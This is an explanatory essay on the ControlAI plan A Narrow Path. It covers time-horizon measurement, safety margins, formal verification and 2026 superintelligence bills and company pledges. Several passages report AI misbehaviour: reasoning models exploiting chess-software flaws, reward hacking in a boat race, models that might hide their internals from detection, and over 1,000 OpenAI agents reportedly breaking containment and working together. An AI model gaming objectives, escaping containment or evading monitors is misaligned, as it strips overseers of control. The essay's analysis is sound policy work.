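where *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, and suppose that β is 1. Its 80% horizon is two and a half hours and its 99% horizon is six minutes, which is what an employer who needs reliable work would want to know. Its 10% horizon is 90 hours. A regulator should care more about that figure, because an attacker who can try again many times doesn't need a reliable assistant.

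The measurement is still rough, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the error range was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times with the older tasks. METR also found that its model had used a different kind of curve fitting from the one it described, and corrected the mistake in March 2026.

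A safety benchmark can be precise and still measure something other than safety. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues cite a study in which about half of the commonly used safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. One of them, TruthfulQA, is supposed to test whether a model avoids common misconceptions, but more capable models do better on it simply because they know more. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only made its model more capable.

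### How a measured line would become a permission

Under Miotti's rule, once a scale exists, scientists find the level at which AI could overpower people, regulators apply a safety factor, and developers may build anything below the resulting limit. Similarly, an engineer who calculates that a bridge will fail at 100 tonnes and uses a safety factor of two sets the limit at 50 tonnes.

Suppose scientists found that the danger begins at a 50% time horizon of 100 hours. (Nobody has proposed this figure, and a real limit would need to cover more than software.) With a safety factor of two, the legal limit would be 50 hours. A new model that measured 45 hours would fall under that limit, but if the measurement were as uncertain as METR's for Opus 4.5, the true value could be as high as 104 hours, past the point where the danger begins. The regulator would do better to apply the limit to the top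 of the error range, which would require a central estimate below about 22 hours.

Fast progress also uses up a safety margin quickly. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* estimated in early 2026 that time horizons were growing tenfold each year, up from about 3.3-fold under METR's older estimate. At the faster rate, a safety factor of two covers less than four months of progress. If a training run came out that far ahead of forecast, the developer could go from the legal limit to the danger line in one step. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but a regulator could hardly have relied on that when setting its margin.

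Dividing by a safety factor also makes sense only on a scale where zero means none of the quantity, as it does for tonnes and hours. Zero on the Celsius scale is the point where water freezes, so water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C. The 0 to 5 ratings in General Scales may have the same problem, since a question rated 4 isn't necessarily twice as demanding as one rated 2. A regulator could subtract a fixed margin instead, but would first have to find out how much more dangerous each extra step is.

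The hardest part is finding the point at which AI systems become dangerous. Engineers know where beams fail partly because they have loaded many beams until they broke, but nobody can run the equivalent test for an AI takeover. Misuse is somewhat easier to study. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from evidence that would clearly persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could make a biological weapon with an AI's help. A trial with a harmless substitute could show roughly when such help becomes effective. Loss of control has no obvious harmless substitute to test, so the danger point would have to come from theory.

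### A theory that predicts before training

Miotti says machine learning researchers have their priorities backwards, because they try to raise scores on brittle benchmarks without asking why the scores rise. He praises a book on the principles of deep learning that looks for physical foundations, and says the field needs much more work like it.

The science of heat shows how useful a theory could be. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that the temperatures between which an engine operates limit its efficiency. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁, where *T*₁ is the temperature of the heat source and *T*₂ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 373 K and surroundings at 293 K, the limit is about 21%. An inventor can calculate this limit before building anything, and no design can exceed it.

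A comparable law for AI might set a maximum level of ability that any algorithm could reach with a given amount of data and computation. A regulator could then set a compute threshold that better algorithms would never make obsolete. No such law exists for the abilities that concern regulators, so forecasters have to extend past trends. The change in METR's figures shows how far off the resulting forecasts can be: time horizons would increase about 11-fold in two years at the older rate of growth, but 100-fold at the newer rate.

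### Writing down what an AI must not do

Even a developer who could predict a system's abilities would need to say which behaviour is forbidden. Miotti asks how to tell an AI that something is off limits in all possible scenarios, and takes his answer from formal methods, a branch of computer science. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must do, and then prove that the program satisfies it. A separate, much simpler program can check each step of the proof. The proof holds for every input the specification covers, including those nobody has tested.

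Miotti says engineers already use such methods for systems such as military helicopters and nuclear plants. The methods have been too expensive for most other software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel (the program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices), took experts 20 person-years.

AI can help reduce the work that formal verification requires. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute in 2024 that the field was making massive progress, partly thanks to AI, and cited AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. When Docker suggested a system like AlphaFold for proving statements about software, Miotti replied that this was possible and would stay within the limits of narrow AI. A regulator could accept proofs from a general model that nobody understands, because a proof checker would reject any that were invalid. People would still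 have to make sure that the specification matches what they want.

Suppose, for example, that a developer proves a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing could rarely provide such a strong guarantee, but the proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right answers.

### Why a neural network is harder

In that example, mathematicians can define exactly what the program does with each input and what counts as a memory error. A neural network is also a mathematical function, and researchers can prove some properties of small networks. For example, they can prove that slight changes to an image's pixels won't change how a network classifies it. A proof for a network with a trillion weights would be far harder, though faster computers and AI provers might help.

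They would not help with the specification. A regulator wants to know that a model will never help anyone make a biological weapon. As Russell and his co-authors pointed out, whether it helps depends on what the user intends and already knows, and nobody has a formula for either. A developer could more easily prove, for example, that the model's output never contains any of 500 listed phrases, by adding a short filter and verifying the filter's code. That proof would be correct but almost worthless, because the output could convey the same information in other words.

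Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, the best-known attempt to deal with this. Miotti credited the researchers David Dalrymple (known as davidad) and Yoshua Bengio with work there on a specification language for AI systems. The approach combines a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of which outcomes in that model are acceptable, and a verifier that checks an AI's proposed action against both.

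This is plausible for an electricity grid. Engineers have good equations for how power flows and can specify that the grid's frequency must stay within a narrow range. If an AI proposed switching off a power station, the verifier could calculate the consequences and block the action if they were unacceptable, without anyone needing to understand the AI. A chatbot's actions, however, are sentences, whose consequences depend on the people who read them. The verifier would need a model of human behaviour good enough to support a proof, and psychology has no such model. The approach therefore best suits AI in well-understood machinery, and no general AI system has a guarantee of this kind today.

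Miotti also suggests that developers could start by proving only the core components of a system, under stated assumptions about its computing power and internet access. He said such a system might still "explode a little bit" but would not take over the world.

Formal proofs would help most with the ban on breakout. A developer can't yet prove that a model won't try to leave its environment, but could prove that parts of the environment contain no flaw of a certain kind. An AI running on a verified kernel could not get out through a bug that the proof excludes. It might still exploit a fault in the chips or persuade an employee to connect it to a network. A proof would not have mattered in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5, because the institute had deliberately switched on internet access.

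### The steam engine

Docker doubted that science has to come first. He said that innovators usually tinker until they have a product, then improve it when it fails or turns out to be somewhat unsafe. The grand theory comes later, he said, citing the steam engine.

The dates support him, because Thomas Newcomen built a practical steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Carnot set out to understand such engines and explained what limits them. Kelvin then based his 1848 temperature scale on Carnot's theory, so Miotti's own favourite example of a successful measurement science depended partly on the steam engine. If the theory of intelligence develops in the same way, researchers may need to build powerful systems before they can understand them.

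Miotti agreed that people can build AI without a theory, since they are already doing so, but said they have no way to make it safe. A factory explosion or plane crash is a tragedy that engineers learn from. But when the "blast radius is all of humanity", he argued, there will be very few chances to try again, and each failure will do enormous damage. He also said researchers don't have to choose between theory and tinkering. They can start now by comparing existing systems with people across many tasks, then improve the tests and build the theory from the results.

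Miotti used the atomic bomb to show what a theory makes possible. Before the first test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they could at least calculate the risk. He added that, even with a theory, some later explosions were far larger than their designers expected. He was probably thinking of Castle Bravo, an American test in 1954. He exaggerated in saying "multiple orders of magnitude", since the yield was about 15 megatons, two and a half times the predicted six. Still, a safety factor of two would not have covered the error, which arose because the designers had overlooked a nuclear reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. Researchers in a young science of intelligence could easily overlook something as important.

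Miotti's reply is convincing if a single failure could kill everyone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay on AI as a normal technology rejects that premise and argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. On that view, society will have many chances to learn from mistakes, and there is no reason to withhold permission until a theory exists.

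Even if the premise is right, weak systems may not teach researchers enough about strong ones. Janků and colleagues think the lessons often don't carry over, because larger models develop properties that smaller ones don't have. If so, each step up in power would involve some risk that no earlier experiment could remove. Phase 2 could make the steps smaller, and a margin could make them safer, but some of that risk would remain.

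### Could guarantees be impossible?

Some researchers doubt that the science can ever deliver what Phase 2 needs. Maier, Maier and David (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that training never quite produces a model that achieves its training objective, although this is commonly assumed. A network of limited size can't represent the perfect solution, limited training data doesn't represent the whole world, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best available weights. Each of these adds an error, and the assumption would hold only if all the errors were zero.

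The objective is also imperfect, because a developer can't write down everything people want. The developer instead uses a measurable stand-in, *M*, which differs from the true goal, *G*, by ξ = *M* − *G*. The danger is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, which is known as Goodhart's law.

Whether that happens depends on how often ξ takes extreme values. Suppose a teacher uses software to mark essays and keeps only the one with the highest mark. If the software makes only small mistakes, the winner from 1,000 essays will usually be better than the winner from ten. But if it occasionally gives an enormous mark to nonsense, the winner from 1,000 will probably be nonsense, and so worse than the winner from ten, where such a mistake will rarely come up.

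Mathematicians have proved versions of this for particular families of probability distributions. When extreme values are more common in *G* than in ξ, further optimization helps. When they are more common in ξ, further optimization can become useless or harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. Maier and colleagues also give real examples. An AI that was supposed to win a boat race circled to collect points and never finished. Reasoning models told to beat a chess program exploited flaws in the software around the game when they judged that they couldn't win by playing.

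Nobody can calculate ξ without a formula for *G*, and if one existed, developers would train on it directly. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance where optimization becomes harmful, or how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. They recommend limiting the optimization of general AI, either by stopping training early "to leave a safety margin" or by restricting model size.

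This is Miotti's rule without the measurement. An engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will fail at ten tonnes or 10,000 can't tell whether a limit of 50 leaves any margin. Similarly, if Maier and colleagues are right, regulators could only guess at a cautious limit, and they couldn't learn when to raise it from any amount of work in Phase 2.

But their argument doesn't rule out every guarantee. An imperfect model isn't necessarily dangerous, and the mathematical results don't show that real AI systems fall into the worst case. Maier and colleagues call that only a "plausible default". Bridges also differ slightly from their drawings, and engineers allow for this by calculating how large the difference can be. Miotti's cancer classifier will misread some scans because of the errors they describe, but if it can output only two labels, it still can't hack a hospital. Their case is strong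 against a promise that a general model will always pursue the goals its developer intends, but much weaker against a proof that a system lacks some channel for acting on the world.

Janků and colleagues think interpretability research may never lead to a full understanding of AI systems, because intelligence is inherently complex. A single artificial neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and abstract ideas may be spread across a whole network. A capable model might also reorganise its internal workings to avoid detection. They add that people might not be able to follow the reasoning of a much smarter system even if the system explained it. They still want governments to fund a science of safe AI, including work on systems that are safe by design.

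*Keep the Future Human* proposes a way to build capable systems without fully understanding them. Developers would combine several AI components with ordinary software. Some components might be impossible to understand, but none would be anywhere near human-level general intelligence by itself. Only the whole system would be general and highly capable. This is promising because people could monitor the messages between components even if they couldn't read the weights. But *Safety is Non-Compositional* proved that safe components can form an unsafe system, so the developer would still need a guarantee about the combination.

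*Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create* goes further and, unlike the pessimists, accepts that controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory. Developers would have to verify their systems formally, take extreme care and expand the systems' abilities gradually, which the paper says would require an almost complete reversal of current priorities and practices. It therefore gives no reason to expect guarantees from the way companies build AI today.

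### When would the restrictions end?

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function", something that makes people do what they would otherwise avoid. Policy proposals often stay vague, and having to name a number makes the people writing them check whether the measures would really hold for that long. Docker thought the figure also gave people something to unite around, and Miotti agreed.

His other reason is practical. Governments need time to build institutions, agree on rules and lay the foundations of a new science, and large projects usually take longer than planned. Miotti thinks that with great effort governments could finish in less than 20 years, though people who know how long institutions take to build tend to tell him that 20 may be too few. He did not derive the figure from an estimate of how long the science would take, so it is better read as the ban's minimum length,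 in line with the plan's wording of "at least 20 years", than as its end date.

It is unclear whether the plan would ever permit superintelligence. Miotti described the goal of Phase 2 as "not super intelligence, but transformative AI", a tool that automates whatever people choose to automate. He called superintelligence a somewhat utopian dream, because more technology can't settle conflicts between people who want incompatible things. These remarks suggest a permanent ban. But he also said that humanity can't risk superintelligence "until we know how to control it", and agreed with Docker that the ban should last as long as it takes to solve the problems of understanding and aligning such systems. In the written summary, Miotti and colleagues say that Phase 2 begins once the world has prevented "rogue superintelligence", which leaves open whether some other kind might be acceptable.

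Phase 2 seems to offer a route to permission for transformative AI but none for superintelligence. Regulators would use the new science to find where AI becomes dangerous and let developers approach that line. Crossing it would require a new decision, and the plan doesn't say who would make it or on what evidence. Even if systems below the line are guaranteed to be safe, Miotti wants societies to decide together which jobs, including political leadership, to leave to people and how to share the wealth that automation creates.

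Other proposals handle the end of restrictions differently. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect superintelligence to arrive, and their July 2026 plan is meant only to slow it down, so it needs no condition for lifting a ban. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay gives society more time to prepare. Aguirre's Keep the Future Human does state a condition for loosening its limit on computation. An international agency could raise the limit if that were safe, for instance once developers could offer "provable safety guarantees", or lower it as algorithms improve.

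### How much risk would be acceptable?

Miotti gives no number for the risk that a permitted system may pose. According to Scholefield and colleagues, he and Akash Wasil argued in an earlier paper that developers should ideally prove they understand how a system "reaches conclusions". Miotti and Wasil admitted that this wasn't possible in practice and suggested assessing more broadly whether risks stay below certain levels.

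Scholefield and colleagues base their own proposal, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, on that idea. Government AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it during development. If an institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country responsible would have to pause the work. The treaty has no fixed term, so a pause could end as soon as the evidence improved. It makes no exception for an international laboratory like GUARD.

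The institutes could require developers to show that risks are below a quantified level, as other dangerous industries must. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors, a less than one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. They don't propose a number for AI, so the institutes would decide what counts as "unacceptable".

The nuclear figure would not work well for AI. If one AI system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk over 20 years would be about 0.2%. With ten such systems whose risks were independent, it would be about 2%. Damage to a reactor's core is also far less serious than extinction, and often harms nobody outside the plant.

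Nuclear engineers can estimate such a small probability because they have records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, and can work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. AI developers have no comparable list of parts and failure rates, so until the science of Phase 2 exists, they could only guess whether a system meets a numerical limit. Setting one would still require regulators to state how much risk they are willing to accept.

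### If the science never arrives

A Narrow Path doesn't include a separate plan for what happens if the science fails. The restrictions on unbounded AI would continue by default, because a developer that can't show a system's limits may not build it, however many years have passed. But governments that had accepted a 20-year effort might not accept an indefinite one, especially if by then smaller and cheaper computers could do what takes a large data centre today.

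Wood's blog, dw2, fills a gap in the plan by making policy depend on how well the science of intelligence goes. Wood compares four policies: urging every developer to be careful, restricting work on superintelligence to one organisation, forbidding the specific steps that might lead to superintelligence, and stopping all major improvements in AI. He would begin by forbidding specific steps, using the plan's Phase 0 as a starting point. He would then consider letting one global organisation develop superintelligence if the science went well, or halting all major improvements if it went badly.

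Agreeing on this in advance is sensible, because a government that has seen no progress for ten years will be under pressure to relax the rules. But Wood admits that it would be much harder to win support for the complete halt, because countries would lose the better medicine, energy and food they hoped to get from improved AI. Under his scheme, countries would have to make the largest sacrifice just when the research had disappointed everyone. He also doesn't say what would count as the research going badly, or who would judge it.

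The chance of success depends partly on how much governments and companies spend. Janků and colleagues cite estimates that safety makes up about 2% of published AI research, and that philanthropists spend $1 on making AI safer for every $250 that companies invest in making it more powerful. The second figure leaves out the companies' own safety work, so it overstates the gap. They also contrast AI with the drug industry, where about 90% of research spending goes on checking quality and safety. They want governments to set up large research centres, and possibly to require developers to set aside money for the work. Without an effort on that scale, 20 years of restrictions could add little to our understanding.

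## Which parts have reached law or company practice?

Neither Britain nor the United States has enacted any of A Narrow Path's bans or licences, but legislators in both countries have introduced bills to ban superintelligence. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced its own safety cases. So far, politicians have shown much more interest in the plan's bans than in its rules on evidence.

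### From a plan to a campaign

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, launched in 2025, is a campaign to get the policies of Phase 0 into national law. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and its precursors, then brief everyone involved in lawmaking, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and try to persuade them to take a position. Anyone can take part without going through ControlAI.

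For the first step, ControlAI reduced A Narrow Path to a few policies that a single country could adopt immediately:

1. Ban the deliberate development of superintelligence.
2. Prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as hacking and automated AI research.
3. Make companies demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities.
4. License advanced AI development.

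These keep most of Phase 0, but the new wording covers only deliberate development. It would miss a company that tried to train a better coding assistant and ended up with a superintelligence, which is the kind of accident Miotti fears. ControlAI's longer brief avoids this gap by forbidding AI that surpasses people in general tasks.

The third policy states the boundedness rule in one line. Taken literally, "before they run it" would require the evidence before any tests, because developers test a model by running it. ControlAI more likely means before the company puts the model to use, but then a dangerous model could already exist by the time anyone examines the evidence.

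The list leaves out the 20-year term, GUARD and the science of Phase 2. ControlAI's 2025 brief for the White House keeps part of Phase 1. It proposes "the biggest deal in human history", in which other countries would accept American safety standards, impose equivalent rules on their own companies and governments, and help pay for research and security. GUARD was meant to attract countries by sharing its results, but the only specific benefit this deal offers them is safety.

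By ControlAI's own figures, the second step has gone well. In a pilot of less than three months, more than 20 British parliamentarians publicly supported the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. ControlAI's current campaign site, *Superintelligent AI*, lists more than 125 supporters in the British Parliament and 30 in Canada's, and more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than most, so the pilot's success rate may not hold for a whole parliament. The British supporters have endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which commits them to much less than the four policies would.

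### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) on 23 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill would permanently ban both systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

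Sanders and Casar had used a lower threshold in a summary they published three weeks earlier, where superintelligence covered systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. An AI that was only as good as a professional at most office work could have counted under the summary, but would not under the first part of the new definition. Miotti would presumably prefer the summary's version, since he thinks the danger begins at about human level.

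The bill would also ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company.

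The bill would immediately pause work on all systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the level at which ControlAI would require a licence. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

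The department could meet this condition for ending the pause by hiring its staff and publishing its rules, even if no one had learned how to predict what a model can do. Safety would then depend on how strict the rules were. ControlAI wanted an independent commission with staggered terms for this reason, but a Cabinet department answers to the president, who could appoint someone opposed to strict rules.

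### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would criminalise the systems that leading companies develop today. Its main evidence is the sponsors' statement, when they announced the bill, that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also objects that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

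A court could read the research trait more narrowly, taking "automate" to mean doing the whole job of AI research without people, which current models don't do. But a model would also qualify if it could greatly accelerate research, and there is now some evidence of that. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. In August, Epoch AI had found no acceleration in its own tests. Whether a doubling counts as "greatly" is debatable, but Reason is probably right about the most capable models. It would be wrong about AI in general, since a network that looks for cancer in scans has none of these traits.

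In this respect the bill is much stricter than A Narrow Path, which forbids an AI from playing a major role in AI research but doesn't forbid the ability to do so. Under the bill, Claude could be illegal even if nobody used it for such research. The sponsors' summary says the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let existing models become legal. But developers have no reliable way to remove a capability from a trained model, and a model that couldn't help with AI research would probably be bad at programming too.

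Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI have a similar worry about banning precursors in only one country. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek a treaty, but its domestic rules would apply even without one.

Another critic, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2026), called the proposal "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI and that he wants to keep benefits such as medical breakthroughs. That answers the objection for narrow medical tools, but not for the large general models that the pause would stop. The Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern about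 superintelligence, also declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach". But Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill.

Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take over in January 2027. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But unfinished bills lapse with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs, and President Trump could veto it if it passed. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

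Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would take up the one condition in A Narrow Path that the critic in *Note 1* called extreme. Casar would keep the restriction "until we have better control on the situation", a condition too vague for anyone to tell when it has been met. When his interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but Reason found that "recursive self-improvement" appears there only once, without a definition. The skinny bill would therefore have to specify how much help an AI may give its developers, which A Narrow Path also left unclear.

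### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME that day, linked the bill and the planned American one to growing fears of systems escaping human control. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, and create powers to monitor and restrict its precursors. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have a duty to seek a global ban.

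The definition is quite different from the American one. It covers a system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace or subvert human authorities, or otherwise stop them from doing their jobs. It doesn't mention intelligence, so it avoids the problem of measuring general intelligence. An AI that did every office job better than people might be legal if it posed no threat to the authorities, while a much narrower hacking system might be illegal if it could disable police or army networks.

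Prosecutors would still have to show what the system could do. The only direct proof would be a successful attack on the state, so they would rely on tests and expert opinion, and dangerous abilities are hard to test for. This makes the powers over precursors important, because they would let the authorities step in earlier.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without government support, which the government has refused to give. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back the bill, and that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. That is fewer than the 125 who support ControlAI's general call for regulation, although some of the 125 may not have seen the letter.

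Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, found the UK government open to narrower action on risks to national security. But it has been slow to legislate. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained last December that the government had yet to introduce a promised bill on advanced AI after more than a year. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

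Supporters are still pressing their case in Parliament. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). Sobel wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. This may be the more realistic way to start talks, because a diplomatic initiative wouldn't require Parliament to pass the bill.

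### Does ControlAI still ask for evidence?

The Direct Institutional Plan still includes the evidence rule and licensing, but ControlAI's 2026 campaign concentrates on prohibition. The campaign site's main message is that governments can prevent the risk of extinction by prohibiting superintelligence. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) asks them to do so before "another warning shot". ControlAI's summary of the British bill mentions a ban, precursors and a treaty, but no licence and no duty to prove anything before training.

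This emphasis makes sense because ControlAI believes that no method exists to control a superintelligence, so no evidence a developer could offer today would justify building one. The evidence rules matter for weaker systems. A lawmaker can also support a ban without learning what a safety case is, which must help in a short briefing.

But dropping the evidence rules would shift the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that a system is superintelligent or has a forbidden precursor. They would often fail to show this with present tests. Miotti and colleagues argued in 2024 that a direct limit on superintelligence would probably not last without the other rules, and their argument applies to a campaign for only that limit.

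ControlAI has also changed what it means by superintelligence. The 2025 brief forbids AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The campaign site now describes superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, another proposal that Sobel supports, defines it as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A system would have to be capable of all three. These newer definitions are easier to present as a national security issue, but they could still allow AI at or slightly above human level, unless a separate rule on precursors covers it.

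### What companies have agreed to do

Before either bill existed, AI companies had promised to stop under certain conditions. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI made similar promises in 2025. The office says none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep their word.

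Less than three weeks later, OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

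These measures resemble ControlAI's proposals on breakout, but a fast shutdown helps only after somebody notices a problem. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The check on staff use is stricter than ControlAI's brief, which doesn't clearly require a licence for a model that a company uses only internally. But both reviews happen after the model has been trained, whereas a regulator could refuse a licence to train it.

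The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more companies. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and the accord doesn't ban superintelligence. Companies signed its voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

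The table compares these measures with ControlAI's proposals. For the British bill, it follows the bill's long title and the published summaries.

| Proposal or commitment | Superintelligence ban | Self-improvement ban | Boundedness rule | Licensing | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path (2024) | Yes, for at least 20 years | Yes, if AI has a major role | Yes | Three licences | Unclear for superintelligence; new science would set limits for other AI |
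| ControlAI's 2025 briefs | Yes | Yes | Yes, through safety cases | Three licences | None |
| Direct Institutional Plan | Yes, if deliberate | Yes, as a precursor | Yes, before a company runs an AI | Yes | None |
| US bill | Yes, permanent | Yes, covers the ability itself | Left to the new department | Charter and approvals after the pause | For the pause only: a staffed department and clear rules |
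| Casar's "skinny bill" (proposed) | No | Yes, undefined | None stated | None stated | "Better control" |
| British bill | Yes | Possible through powers over precursors | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's procedures | No | No | Safety cases that OpenAI adopted voluntarily | No; internal reviews | Not applicable |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No; outside auditors | Not applicable |

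A licence differs from company practice mainly in what happens when the evidence is weak. If OpenAI's reviewers reject a model, the company is bound only by its own choice to follow their decision. Its managers could overrule them or change the procedure, and releasing the model could still be lawful. If a regulator refuses a licence, the company breaks the law by going ahead.

Outside auditors are more independent than a company's own staff, but the companies hire them and could replace them. An auditor may find that a company's controls are poor or that it ignores them. Under a voluntary accord, that finding wouldn't legally stop a training run or a release. Audits could still help a future regulator by creating records and training people to examine AI companies.

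Casar says that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The charter in his bill is the only 2026 measure in the table that clearly lets someone outside the company refuse permission, but no company will need one unless Congress passes the bill.
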